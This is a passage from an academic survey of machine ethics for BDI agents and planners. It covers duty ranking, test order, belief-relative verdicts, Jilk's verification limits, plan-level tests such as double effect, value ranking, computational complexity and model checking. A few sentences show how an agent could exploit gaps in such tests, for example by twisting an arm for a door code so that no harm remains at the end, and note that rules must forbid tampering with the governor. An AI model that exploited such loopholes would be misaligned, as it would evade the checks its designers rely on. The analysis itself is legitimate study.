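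The designer has to rank a duty-first principle highest to make duty prevail. Under this principle, any feasible action that the moral rules require is acceptable, whether or not the agent wants to do it. Lower-ranked principles add desire as a criterion when no duty applies or when several actions would fulfil the duty. The woman then helps with the pram, and if she can help by lifting either the front or the back, she can choose the end she prefers.

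Such a principle must not accept everything in A_m, because most good actions are not duties. Someone with a free evening can nearly always find a feasible good deed, such as phoning a lonely aunt or picking up litter, and an agent that put all of these above its desires would hardly ever do something just because it wanted to. Programmers choose the list of ratings, so they could add one for obligatory actions, but none of the ratings in Cointe and colleagues' examples marks an action as required.

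A designer could also give the agent a desire to do its duty. Every duty would then be in A_d, and the strict intersection would no longer exclude duties for being undesired. Cointe and colleagues would resist this. When they compare their model with one that treats values as sources of emotion, they insist on keeping values separate from desires, so that an agent can tell its moral motives from its other ones and explain how it reconciled them. If the woman in the pram case had a built-in desire to do her duty, the record would show only that she wanted to help.

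### The order of the tests

If each test is applied to each action separately, and the beliefs, desires and rules stay fixed, the order of the tests does not change which actions survive. An action survives if it passes every test, and its result on each test does not depend on which actions the other tests have removed. Order affects only the amount of computation, because running a quick test early leaves fewer actions for a slow one.

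The result does depend on the order of the tests if one of them compares actions with each other, such as a rule to choose the least harmful available option. Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward at night and measures harm by the number of patients it would wake.

| Route | Patients woken | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | no, out of order |
| Main corridor | 2 | yes |
| Fire door, with alarm | 5 | yes |

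If the robot tests feasibility first, the corridor and the fire door remain, and it then uses the harm test to pick the corridor. If it applies the harm test first, it picks the lift and discards the other two routes. The feasibility test then rules out the lift, so the robot has no route, although it could have used the corridor.

Testing feasibility first is clearly right here, but it is harder to say when to apply the desire test. Suppose the robot could also leave the medicine until morning, which is feasible and wakes nobody but serves none of its goals. If the robot minimises harm over all feasible options, it picks waiting, which the desire test then rejects, so again no option is left. If it applies the desire test first, it takes the corridor and wakes two patients whom it could have let sleep. In that order, the robot's goals determine which harms it compares. Whether this is acceptable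 depends on how urgently the ward needs the medicine, so a programmer who chooses the order is making a moral decision, even if they treat it as a technical detail.

In the ethical judgment process, a moral rule rates one kind of action or value at a time and does not take the alternatives as input. An ethical principle does take a set of actions as one of its inputs, so a designer can write the least-harm test as a principle. The agent applies it once it knows which actions are feasible.

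### Choices that depend on the menu

The judgment function also compares actions, which is why the starving orphan's theft stops being right once there is an honest way to get the apple. Cointe and colleagues do not apply their formulas to this example, but two principles can reproduce the change. The preferred principle accepts any feasible, wanted action that breaks no rule, and the fallback accepts any feasible, wanted action whether or not it breaks a rule.

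| Action | Preferred principle | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Go hungry | wrong | wrong |
| Steal the apple | wrong | right |
| Ask for the apple, if the shopkeeper is generous | right | right |

Without the generous shopkeeper, stealing is the best row in the table. With her, asking beats it.

A fixed ranking still explains the orphan's choices, with asking first, stealing second and going hungry last. The economist Amartya Sen found choices that no fixed ranking explains. In an example that Bossert and Suzumura quote from him, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket holds two apples, she takes one. Adding the second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing.

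Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices violate the usual axioms of choice theory, but they are consistent given the table manners she is following.

An agent whose verdicts on each action never change could not behave like the guest. Comparing those verdicts amounts to applying a fixed ranking, so adding a second apple cannot make the agent prefer the first apple to nothing. The designer has to let verdicts change with the available actions. Moral rules in Cointe and colleagues' format allow this, because a rule may specify a situation, such as the agent's belief that only one apple remains.

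Bossert and Suzumura write the same norm as a forbidden pair consisting of the one-apple menu and the apple. They then ask whether a single preference relation explains the person's choices among the options the norm allows. A single relation does explain the guest's choices, since she prefers an apple to nothing and, out of politeness, declines only the last one.

Their first theorem establishes exactly when such an explanation exists. A person's choices reveal x to be at least as good as y if she chose x from some menu on which the norm also allowed y. A preference relation and the norm together explain all her choices if and only if she never passes over an allowed option that her choices reveal to be at least as good as every allowed option on the menu. A screened agent chooses in nearly the same way, since it removes the forbidden options and then picks the best of the rest.

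However, the observer has to know the norm independently of the person's choices. If he can invent a norm after seeing them, he can forbid whatever the person did not choose from each menu, and any record of choices will pass the test. An agent's rules can explain its behaviour in a testable way only if the designer wrote them down before the agent acted.

Bossert and Suzumura also retell an example in which the menu provides information. Someone accepts a cup of tea at a distant acquaintance's house but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She never wanted the cocaine, but the offer has changed her opinion of the host. A BDI agent could make the same choices only if, before screening its options, it revised its beliefs based on what others offered it.

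### Verdicts depend on beliefs

An agent computes A_d, A_c, A_m and A_r from its beliefs and rules, so a rightful action is one that the agent's own information supports. In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues claim only that an agent designed to choose only actions it judges ethical will, at every moment, behave in a way it judges ethical. They add that a new judgment may contradict an earlier one if the agent's knowledge changes, including its moral rules and principles.

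In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives to Peter, whom he believes to be poor. Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor man, so he judges the gift unethical. When Cointe and colleagues replace Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, the same program classifies the gift as ethical. Both judgments follow correctly from their premises, so checking the reasoning would not show which man is wrong about Peter.

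Besides holding false beliefs, the agent may have an incomplete list of an action's consequences. For example, it may rate a gift of peanuts as generous without knowing about an allergy. A rule may also be missing. The best action may not be among the candidates, in which case A_r contains the best of a poor selection. The definitions guarantee that a rightful action satisfies the principles in fact, as well as in the agent's judgment, provided that the beliefs are true, the descriptions complete and the rules sound.

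Small error rates also add up when an agent considers many candidates. Suppose the moral test wrongly passes 1% of bad actions, the agent considers 50 bad candidates, and the errors are independent of each other. The chance that at least one bad action gets through is

- 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With 200 bad candidates it is about 87%. To keep the chance down to 1% with 50 candidates, the test could pass no more than about one bad action in 5,000.

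An agent still has to choose among the actions that pass the moral test. If it chooses by how well they serve its goals, it may well prefer an impermissible action that passed by mistake, since cheating and theft are often effective. A search that produces more candidates makes this worse, because it finds more effective actions and gives the moral test more chances to fail.

The 39% figure assumes that errors are independent. If a single false belief caused every error, the chance of at least one failure would be only 1%, but all 50 bad actions would then get through together. Adding a second, fully independent moral check with the same error rate would cut the 39% to about 0.5%. Such independence is hard to get when both checks rely on the same beliefs. For example, a military robot that has mistaken a hospital for a barracks will approve the attack even if it checks the laws of war repeatedly.

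### Two promises

Even an agent who has true beliefs and whose actions all pass every test can end up with only wrong options. Suppose a woman promises on Monday to drive her mother to hospital at nine on Friday morning. On Tuesday she promises her manager that she will open the office at that same time on Friday. Neither promise breaks a rule when she makes it, but her moral rules forbid breaking promises, and on Friday she will have to break one.

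The ethical judgment process evaluates only immediate actions, so it would permit both promises. Bratman's compatibility filter could do better here, although it has no moral content. By Tuesday the woman already intends to be at the hospital on Friday, so the filter would remove the option of being at the office at the same time. This would work only if she intended to keep her promise to her mother, because otherwise there would be no plan for the filter to compare the new promise with.

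Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives a condition for rules that never lead into a dead end like this. His agent acts and then perceives something, over and over. The record of its actions and perceptions so far is a history, and the rules divide all possible histories into good and bad. Let G be the set of good histories, Y the set of actions and X the set of perceptions, and write hyx for the history h followed by action y and perception x. The rules are "viable" if

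- the empty history is in G
- for every h in G and every x in X, there is a y in Y such that hyx is in G

An agent starts with the empty history, which is good, and can extend any good history by another good step. By induction, it always has a good action available. Under the rule about promises, this fails if a history counts as good until somebody breaks a promise, because just before nine on Friday the woman's history is still good but has no good continuation.

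Jilk does not discuss how to repair such rules, but the condition suggests a method. The designer can reclassify as bad every history that has no good continuation. This may leave earlier histories with no good continuation, so the designer repeats the step until nothing changes. In the woman's case, this works back from Friday to Tuesday, and making the second promise becomes wrong in itself. If the reclassification reaches the empty history, nothing the agent does can guarantee that it will obey the rules, and the designer has to say which breaches are worse than others.

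As worded, the condition lets the good action y depend on the perception x, which comes only after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent has to give a patient one of two drugs and learns only afterwards which of them the patient is allergic to. For each allergy, the other drug would have been right, so the condition holds even though neither drug is a safe choice beforehand.

The proof Jilk then gives relies on a stronger condition, that some single action keeps the history good whatever the agent perceives next. The two versions are equivalent if the latest perception never affects whether a history is good. Jilk calls such rules consequence-independent. Under them, whether the agent acted well depends on what it did given what it knew, so it would not be at fault for an allergy that nobody could have detected.

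### What a program can verify

Once a designer has found viable rules, the next step is to check that an agent obeys them. In his main theorem, Jilk proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it always chooses good actions.

The theorem assumes that the agent follows a computable policy, meaning that a program determines the agent's next action from its history. It also assumes that the rules are viable and non-trivial, so that some histories are good and some are bad. Some policies then always obey the rules, and others sometimes break them. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide in general whether another program computes a function with a given property, if some computable functions have the property and some lack it.

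The proof also needs an obedient policy that a program could carry out. Viability alone does not ensure that one exists, but it does if a program can decide which histories are good and the agent has only finitely many actions and perceptions, because a program can then search for a good action at each step.

Jilk calls the result unsurprising. It rules out a single procedure for checking all agents, but a person may still prove that a particular agent obeys its rules. His example is an agent that never acts. The theorem also does not apply if the designer builds only agents with a finite number of possible states, a restriction that makes model checking feasible. For more complex agents, Jilk thinks manual proof would be a heavy burden, because developers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the code. For an agent that learns, the proof would also have to cover everything the agent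 might experience.

Screening reduces this burden, because a filter can enforce the rules whatever the rest of the agent is like. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a component that receives the agent's history and its next proposed action, and passes the action to the motors only if the rules allow it. Otherwise, it must substitute an action that they allow. If the rules are viable, such an action always exists, and in the worst case the governor can find it by trying every action in turn. Developers need to prove the governor correct only once. After that, they only have to confirm that it is installed properly.

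Blocking the forbidden action would be enough only if doing nothing were always permissible. That is plausible for an armed robot, which can usually hold its fire, but not for a robot carrying a patient downstairs.

For Jilk's governor to work, a program must be able to decide whether the rules allow an action, which excludes some rules. Jilk thinks the hardest case is an agent that builds a successor, because the governor would have to work out whether an arbitrary new program will also obey the rules. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and developers must revise the rules whenever they change the agent's sensors or motors.

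Jilk's last objection applies to any design that tests actions as a BDI agent represents them. His example is an agent with an inner component that labels each forthcoming action "Good" or "Bad". The developers can easily build this component to always output "Good", and prove that it does. This proves that the agent has good intentions, but what it does depends on all the other components. Jilk argues that verifying a module that reasons about abstract beliefs and actions is more meaningful, but still leaves out the steps from sensor readings to beliefs and from chosen actions to movements.

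He uses the rule "never kill a human" as an example and assumes that the agent can recognise humans. The designer still has to define killing. A list of methods and weapons will never be complete, and an agent that gains something from a death may find a method not on the list. Defining killing as causing death avoids the need for a list, but the agent must then decide what counts as a cause and how much risk to others counts as killing them.

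Jilk directs these arguments at claims of certainty about general artificial intelligence, which would have to cope with any environment. He accepts that checking abstract rules can be useful for a system in a narrow and regulated domain, where a designer has some hope of listing the relevant actions and describing their consequences correctly.

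## Screening whole plans, and what the tests cost to compute

A surgeon injures a patient when she cuts into his abdomen, but she cures him if she then removes his inflamed appendix and stitches the wound. The ethical judgment process rates single, immediate actions, so it has to rate the cut without information about whether the stitches will follow. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, applies moral tests to whole plans, which are sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal.

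The main argument for screening whole plans comes from utilitarianism. A utilitarian agent that judged each step separately could never accept a temporary loss, even when a much larger gain depended on it. The doctrine of double effect gives another reason, because whether a harm is a means or a side effect depends on how later steps use it.

### Six tests for one plan

In this model, a state consists of the facts that hold at one moment, and each action has preconditions and effects. Some events, such as a trolley rolling on, happen by themselves at set times. The designer gives every action and every fact a number u, which is negative for bad ones and positive for good ones. The value of a state is the sum of u over its facts. Let a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ be the plan's actions and sₙ the state in which the plan ends. Five of the tests are:

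- Deontological: u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in the plan.
- Utilitarian: u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ the agent could reach.
- Do-no-harm: any bad fact in sₙ would still hold whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped.
- Asimovian: no other plan would have avoided any bad fact in sₙ. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots both to injure people and to let them come to harm through inaction.
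- Do-no-instrumental-harm: no bad fact in sₙ is a means to the goal.

A fact is a means to a goal if the plan would miss that goal once somebody deleted the fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions. With this definition, Lindner and colleagues can state double effect formally. A plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ
2. u(g) > 0 for at least one goal fact g
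3. u(g) ≥ 0 for every goal fact g
4. no fact f that holds in sₙ and has u(f) < 0 is a means to a goal fact
5. u(sₙ) > 0

The appendix operation is the plan ⟨cut, remove, stitch⟩. Cutting opens a wound and leaves a scar. Removing the appendix cures the patient if the wound is open, and stitching closes the wound. Suppose the designer values the cure at 5, continuing illness at −5, an open wound at −2 and a scar at −1, and gives everything else, including the three actions, a value of 0. The goal is the cure. The plan ends with a cured patient, a closed wound and a scar, so u(sₙ) = 5 − 1 = 4.

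The operation passes the double effect test. No action is bad in itself, and the only goal fact is good. The scar is the only bad fact at the end, and it is not a means, because the patient would recover just as well if the cut left no scar. The total is positive. The plan also passes the utilitarian test, since no reachable state is worth more than 4.

Operating fails the do-no-harm test, because skipping the cut would have avoided the scar. Doing nothing always passes that test, because an empty plan has no actions to skip, so a surgeon who followed it would leave the patient ill. Operating also fails the Asimovian test, and so does doing nothing, because the operation would have prevented the illness, so no plan passes.

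The table also includes two trolley cases that Lindner and colleagues use, and the same operation without the stitches. In both trolley cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the other, she can stop it only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into its path. The designer assigns 1 to each life and −1 to each death, and also marks pushing as bad in itself.

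| Test | Operation | Operation, no stitches | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permits | permits | permits | forbids |
| Utilitarian | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
| Do-no-harm | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Asimovian | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Double effect | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |

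If the surgeon doesn't stitch the wound, it is still open at the end, and it is a means to the cure because the surgeon needed it to reach the appendix. The cut is the same action, with the same value and immediate effects, whether or not stitches follow, so the two operations could not be distinguished by testing the cut alone.

The full operation passes only because these tests examine the final state. The open wound was a means there too, but it is gone by the end. A robot could exploit this. If it twists a man's arm until he reveals a door code and then lets go, the pain is over when the plan ends, and the plan passes do-no-instrumental-harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding special facts that become true when harm occurs and stay true. This is enough for do-no-harm, since the fact would not have become true without the arm-twisting. For the instrumental test, the designer would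 also have to make revealing the code depend on the lasting fact, because otherwise the man would still have talked with that fact removed.

The fifth condition of double effect can forbid a plan that is better than doing nothing, because it adds up the values of all facts in the final state, including those the plan did not affect. Suppose a lifeboat can save five of twenty swimmers, and each survivor counts for 1 and each drowned swimmer for −1. The rescue ends at 5 − 15 = −10, so double effect forbids it, although doing nothing ends at −20. Comparing the plan with doing nothing would fix this.

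### What counts as a means

In an earlier workshop version, Lindner and colleagues explain why the definition of a means has to depend on what would have happened otherwise. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under a definition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed in 2017, a fact is a means to a later effect if an earlier step required that fact. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea and comes before serving Alice, so his wish would count as a means to Alice's tea. But Alice still gets her tea if Bob's wish is deleted, so a deletion test correctly rules it out as a means.

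The test has to try deleting every combination of an effect's occurrences, because deleting them one at a time or all at once can give the wrong answer. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, and either gives enough light to find an object, then the light is a means to finding it, but this shows only when both effects are deleted together. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp as it was, while deleting one changes it. Trying every combination is the part of the test that takes the most computation.

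HERA, a software library for robots that judges single decisions, treats causes in the same way. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel represent each decision as a network of actions and consequences and apply several moral principles to it. They give three reasons for using more than one principle. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the principles conflict, and designers can give robots different moral outlooks. Their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, uses the library to explain its judgments.

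In one case, a care robot tells an unmotivated old man that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. The lie works, and his health improves. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, while double effect forbids it because his false belief is the means to his health. HERA's version of double effect also handles the lifeboat case better, since it adds up only the consequences the action causes.

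This view of causes can also leave out a relevant death. In one case, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save the three other people on board by throwing the biggest man into the sea. Double effect permits this in HERA. The man would have drowned anyway, so by the library's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death, and the death is not weighed at all. Someone who thinks the crew kills him will reject that verdict.

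In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) instead trace causes forward from the action. Their program, written in a logic-programming language called answer set programming, has four parts. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model records which events caused which. A model of the Good then assigns values to the events, and a model of the Right determines whether the action is permissible. Their version of the doctrine of double effect consists of three prohibitions, which Berreby's later thesis repeats. One of them forbids an action whose bad effect causes a good one.

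Tracing and deleting give different results when the good effect has a backup cause. Suppose a doctor kills one patient to give his liver to another, and a courier would have delivered a donated liver if the killing had not supplied one. If we delete the death from the plan's effects, the second patient still recovers, so the death is not a means by the definition for plans, and the condition about means does not rule out the killing. Another condition of double effect still could, for instance if the designer has marked killing as bad in itself, or if the death counts for as much as the recovery, so that the total is not positive. Berreby and colleagues' rule would forbid the killing, because the cure did come from it.

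They test their program on a doctor who chooses among three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. Under treatment Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only thanks to organs from the 30 who die. The verdicts depend on what the doctor counts as good:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Good = helpfulness: double effect | Good = helpfulness: act utilitarianism | Good = right to life: double effect | Good = right to life: act utilitarianism |
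|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |

If helpfulness is the only value, the doctor subtracts deaths from cures, and Gamma scores highest with 20. If the right to life is the only standard, every patient the treatment does not kill counts as a good result, whether cured or not. Alpha then scores highest with 80 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. The program's reasoning is correct both times, but replacing the account of the Good changes the utilitarian choice from Gamma to Alpha. The doctrine of double effect rules out Gamma in both versions because its cures depend on deaths.

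Berreby and colleagues' framework follows one action through all its later consequences, but it does not yet judge several chosen actions together, and they leave such plans to future work. They also say that they handle intention only implicitly: they treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it.

### A planner that excludes unacceptable steps

The tests so far apply to finished plans. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, build the moral test into the planner. The agent sets a minimum standard for each of its values and scores each fact on each value. A fact is acceptable if it meets the standard on every value. The planner may use only actions that make acceptable facts true.

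In their example, the agent requires a score of at least 2 on value P and 1 on value Q. Fact p₁ is unacceptable because it scores 1 on P, even though it scores 2 on Q. Facts p₂, p₃ and p₄ pass. The agent starts with p₁ and p₂ and wants p₄. It can get there through p₃ in two ways, one of which removes p₁. The planner excludes a third route because it would bring about p₁ together with p₄. Wyner and colleagues programmed the example in Prolog, and the program returned only the two acceptable plans.

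One of the two plans leaves p₁ in place, because the rule stops the agent from introducing bad facts but does not require it to remove those that already hold. A stricter rule in the same paper requires an action to remove any unacceptable fact among its preconditions. The second plan still passes, because none of its actions has p₁ as a precondition.

The method takes little computation because the planner can check each type of action once, before it starts to search, and then has fewer actions to combine. But it goes back to judging actions one at a time, so an agent that finds open wounds unacceptable can never use the surgeon's cut, however good the result. The rule also restricts only the facts that an action makes true, not those it makes false. If a designer records that Bob is alive but has no separate fact for his death, the rule will allow an action that makes "Bob is alive" false.

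### Excluding options or ranking them

Wyner and colleagues' planner treats morality as a hard filter, whereas *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks moral values and desires in a single list. It expresses each value as a formula about the whole plan, which avoids the problem with final states. The formulas use a temporal logic where G means "always" and F means "eventually". G¬pain is false if the robot hurts anybody at any point. The surgeon can have a more lenient value, G(wound → F¬wound), which requires that every wound eventually close.

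The values come in ranked sets Ω₁, …, Ωₘ. To compare two plans, the agent looks at which values in Ω₁ each plan satisfies. If one plan satisfies every value the other does and at least one more, the agent prefers it. If both satisfy exactly the same values, the agent moves on to Ω₂, and so on. In a variant, the agent counts the satisfied values at each rank.

The agent's desires form a separate set, Ω_D, which the designer inserts into the ranking of values at rank μ, the agent's "degree of morality". With m ranks of values, μ runs from 1 to m + 1. When μ is m + 1, the agent consults its desires only to break ties between morally equal plans, and when μ is 1, it consults its values only after its desires.

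Grandi and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital robot that is delivering blood when someone blocks its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its top value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It desires to arrive, and to arrive without delay.

| Degree of morality | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
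|---|---|---|
| 3 (both values above desires) | ask | ask |
| 2 (only safety above desires) | horn | ask |
| 1 (desires first) | horn | horn |

They conclude that this robot's degree should always be 2 or 3, so that safety ranks above its goals. With this restriction, the top rank works like a hard filter whenever some plan is safe. When no plan is safe, a filter returns nothing, but a ranking still returns a plan.

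Robert Nozick gives a well-known argument for exclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats other people's rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations. In one of his cases, punishing an innocent man would calm a mob that is about to kill and burn. Someone who only wanted to minimize rights violations would punish him. Nozick objects that the man has only one life, and that benefits to other people do not make up for what he loses. He calls the view he rejects a "utilitarianism of rights". Berreby and colleagues program this view when they use the right to life as their account of the Good, and the program then selects Alpha, which kills 20 patients. A side constraint against killing would rule out all three treatments, as their program's rule against killing does.

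An engineering argument also supports exclusion. If a designer assigns a finite penalty to a wrong and lets the agent add up gains and losses, a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty. A filter or a top-ranked value prevents this trade-off.

The case for weighing duties starts from the fact that some duties give way to more important ones. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross says that he would break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose if he could prevent a serious accident by doing so. A filter that forbids breaking promises would wrongly rule this out. Even Nozick leaves open whether side constraints hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because a robot that moves at all has some tiny chance of hurting somebody. If it minimised the probability of danger before considering anything else, it would never deliver any blood.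 Grandi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the environment is known and that the outcome of each action is certain.

Their ranking does not weigh reasons either. At degree 3, the robot will accept any delay to avoid annoying one person. To represent an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, they lower the degree to 2, so whoever sets the degree makes the comparison between annoyance and urgency. It also seems wrong to describe a robot as less moral because it hurries to help a patient. It would be better to add a value, "the patient gets blood in time", and rank it above the one about annoyance. The degree could then stay at 3, and the robot would sound its horn for moral reasons.

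Ranking has an advantage over plain exclusion when an agent cannot satisfy all its values. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, and look for the largest sets of values that the agent can still satisfy. If the only choices are to kill someone or to leave a door open, each choice satisfies one value and violates another. Neither counting the satisfied values nor comparing the sets favours sparing the person, so the agent needs the ranking to decide.

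Once a plan violates a top-ranked value, further violations of that value don't count against it. G¬dangerous is either true or false of a whole plan, so if every available plan involves at least one dangerous act, a plan with ten is no worse on that value than a plan with one, and the robot's desires may decide between them. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy by degree.

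A designer therefore has reason to combine the methods. Exclusion suits wrongs that none of the agent's desires could justify, and the agent can rank those wrongs by severity when every option involves one. The designer has to let the agent compare amounts when the stakes vary from case to case, as they do with a promise or a horn blast.

### What each test costs

A test is useful only if the agent can finish it. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with the size of its description. A problem is in P if some program always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. A problem is in PSPACE if some program always solves it using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and the best known methods for solving them can take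 exponential time.

Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For do-no-harm, such a proof is a list of steps the agent could have skipped to avoid the harm. Nobody has found a fast general method for the hardest problems in this class, the co-NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The results in the upper part of the table come from Lindner and colleagues and concern a plan the agent already has. Those in the lower part come from Grandi and colleagues.

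| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the plan pass the deontological test? | in P |
| Does it pass do-no-harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Does it pass do-no-instrumental-harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Does it pass double effect? | co-NP-complete |
| Does it pass the utilitarian test? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it pass the Asimovian test? | PSPACE-complete |
| Which of two given plans ranks higher? | in P |
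| Can any plan satisfy all the values? | PSPACE-complete |
| Has the agent given up no more values than necessary? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there a better plan than this one? | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test is easy to compute because the agent only looks up a number for each action, but the utilitarian test is hard because the agent must compare the plan with everything else it could do. The proof of this hardness turns an arbitrary planning problem into a moral one by adding two facts, each with a value of 1. The agent can always bring about the first, but it can bring about the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that achieves only the first fact has a total value of 1, so it is permissible only if no plan can reach 2, that is, only if the original problem has no solution. A fast utilitarian test would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given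 planning problem has a solution.

The do-no-harm test is hard to compute for the same reason as the lamp and candle example. Each of n steps can be kept in the plan or left out, which makes 2ⁿ combinations. A program that simulates a million combinations per second needs about a second for 20 steps, 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

These classes describe the worst case, and an agent will often need less computation. The instrumental test depends only on the occurrences of a harmful effect, so a 60-step plan that causes a certain harm three times requires eight simulations for that harm rather than 2⁶⁰. The other four conditions of double effect are quick to check, and a plan that fails one of them needs no further test. An agent can also reduce the computation for the utilitarian test by considering only short plans, because any better plan is then short enough to write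 down and check.

The computation required gives designers another reason to use exclusion for simple prohibitions on types of action. Ranking takes little computation if the agent only has to choose between plans it has already found, but proving that no better plan exists is as hard as planning. Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot will often have no guarantee of finding a plan that no other plan beats, and they suggest looking for approximations or simpler languages for writing values.

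### Looking wide or looking far

One way to save time is to simplify the situation before applying a test. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe two ways of doing so. An agent can distinguish fewer people and relationships, which reduces what they call breadth, or predict fewer steps ahead, which reduces depth. They represent the situation as a network and define breadth b as the number of nodes plus the number of links. Depth H is the number of steps. With a budget B, they assume that

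- αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B, with α, β > 0 and p ≥ 1

The first term is the computation needed to represent the situation, and the second is the computation needed to simulate it. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with a breadth of 40 only 2.

The trade-off follows directly from the assumed formula, so the example does not show how steep it is for a real agent. Kanwal and colleagues present their general bounds on computation as conjectures. The formula also omits the search through possible plans, which can grow exponentially with depth, so the actual trade-off may be much steeper.

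They use a simulated online community to show the effects of a short horizon. The community has five people: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
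|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, but one who looks ten steps ahead does not, even though both have the same values and the same correct model of the community. Reducing breadth leads to the same mistake. If moderators treat the extremists and the connector as one group, they cannot choose to sanction only the extremists, however far ahead they look.

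Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this reversal, so the example shows that it can happen but not how often. They also let the moderator with the merged group predict the community's development perfectly. A real agent that ignored the differences between people would probably also make worse predictions.

Hard rules reduce computation because the agent can drop forbidden plans without simulating them further. But a rule has to hold for every person the agent represents and at every step it considers. As the agent considers more people or more steps, fewer plans pass, and Kanwal and colleagues note that eventually none may be left. An agent that considers few people or steps may therefore find a plan permissible only because it hasn't looked far enough to see the problem.

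### What an agent can claim when time runs out

An agent that stops a test early can still reject a plan if it has already found a violation. Suppose it is testing a plan against the do-no-harm principle and finds that skipping step 7 would avoid an injury. The plan fails, and further computation can't change that. The agent can show a person the step, and the person can check the result by simulating the plan once more without it.

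Not finding an objection is much weaker evidence. A plan with 20 steps has about a million combinations of steps to skip. If exactly one combination reveals an avoidable harm and the agent tries 10,000 at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding that combination. The agent may report which combinations it tried, but it must not call the plan permissible. It can also report partial results, for example that a plan meets every other condition of double effect but the agent has not finished checking the one about means.

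When a test compares plans, the agent can claim to have chosen the best of the plans it examined. Grandi and colleagues point out that this claim is easy to explain, because there is always a particular value, or set of values, on which the chosen plan did better than the other. For example, "I asked her to move because the horn would have annoyed her" fully justifies preferring one plan to another, but it does not show that no third plan was better than both.

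Sometimes an agent can also work out how much the unexamined future could matter. In the community example, each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the two options cannot differ by more than 1 at any step, everything after step 10 can change the comparison by at most 0.9¹¹ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.1. The difference at that point is only 0.13, so the moderator cannot yet know that the answer is right, although it is. After 40 steps, the remaining future can change the comparison by at most 0.13, while the difference is at least 0.18, so the moderator can stop. This works only if the agent knows a limit on how bad a later step could be.

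Designers can avoid some of these problems by running the slow tests in advance. If an agent chooses from a library of prewritten plans, as most BDI agents do, programmers can spend days checking a plan that the agent will need within seconds. The result holds for the starting conditions they tested, so the agent has to confirm that those conditions are still met before using the plan. This check usually takes much less time than repeating the test.

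## Machine-checked verification of ethical choice

Programmers who check plans in advance can also check the part of the agent that chooses between them. In model checking, a tool explores every state the program can reach and checks whether a stated property holds in each, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases the tester tries.

### How a model checker works

Take the hospital robot that can deliver medicine by the lift, the main corridor or an alarmed fire door. The lift may or may not work, and the corridor may be clear or blocked, which makes four cases. Suppose the ward wants the robot to use the fire door only when both other routes are closed:

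- □(uses(fire_door) → B(lift_broken) ∧ B(corridor_blocked))

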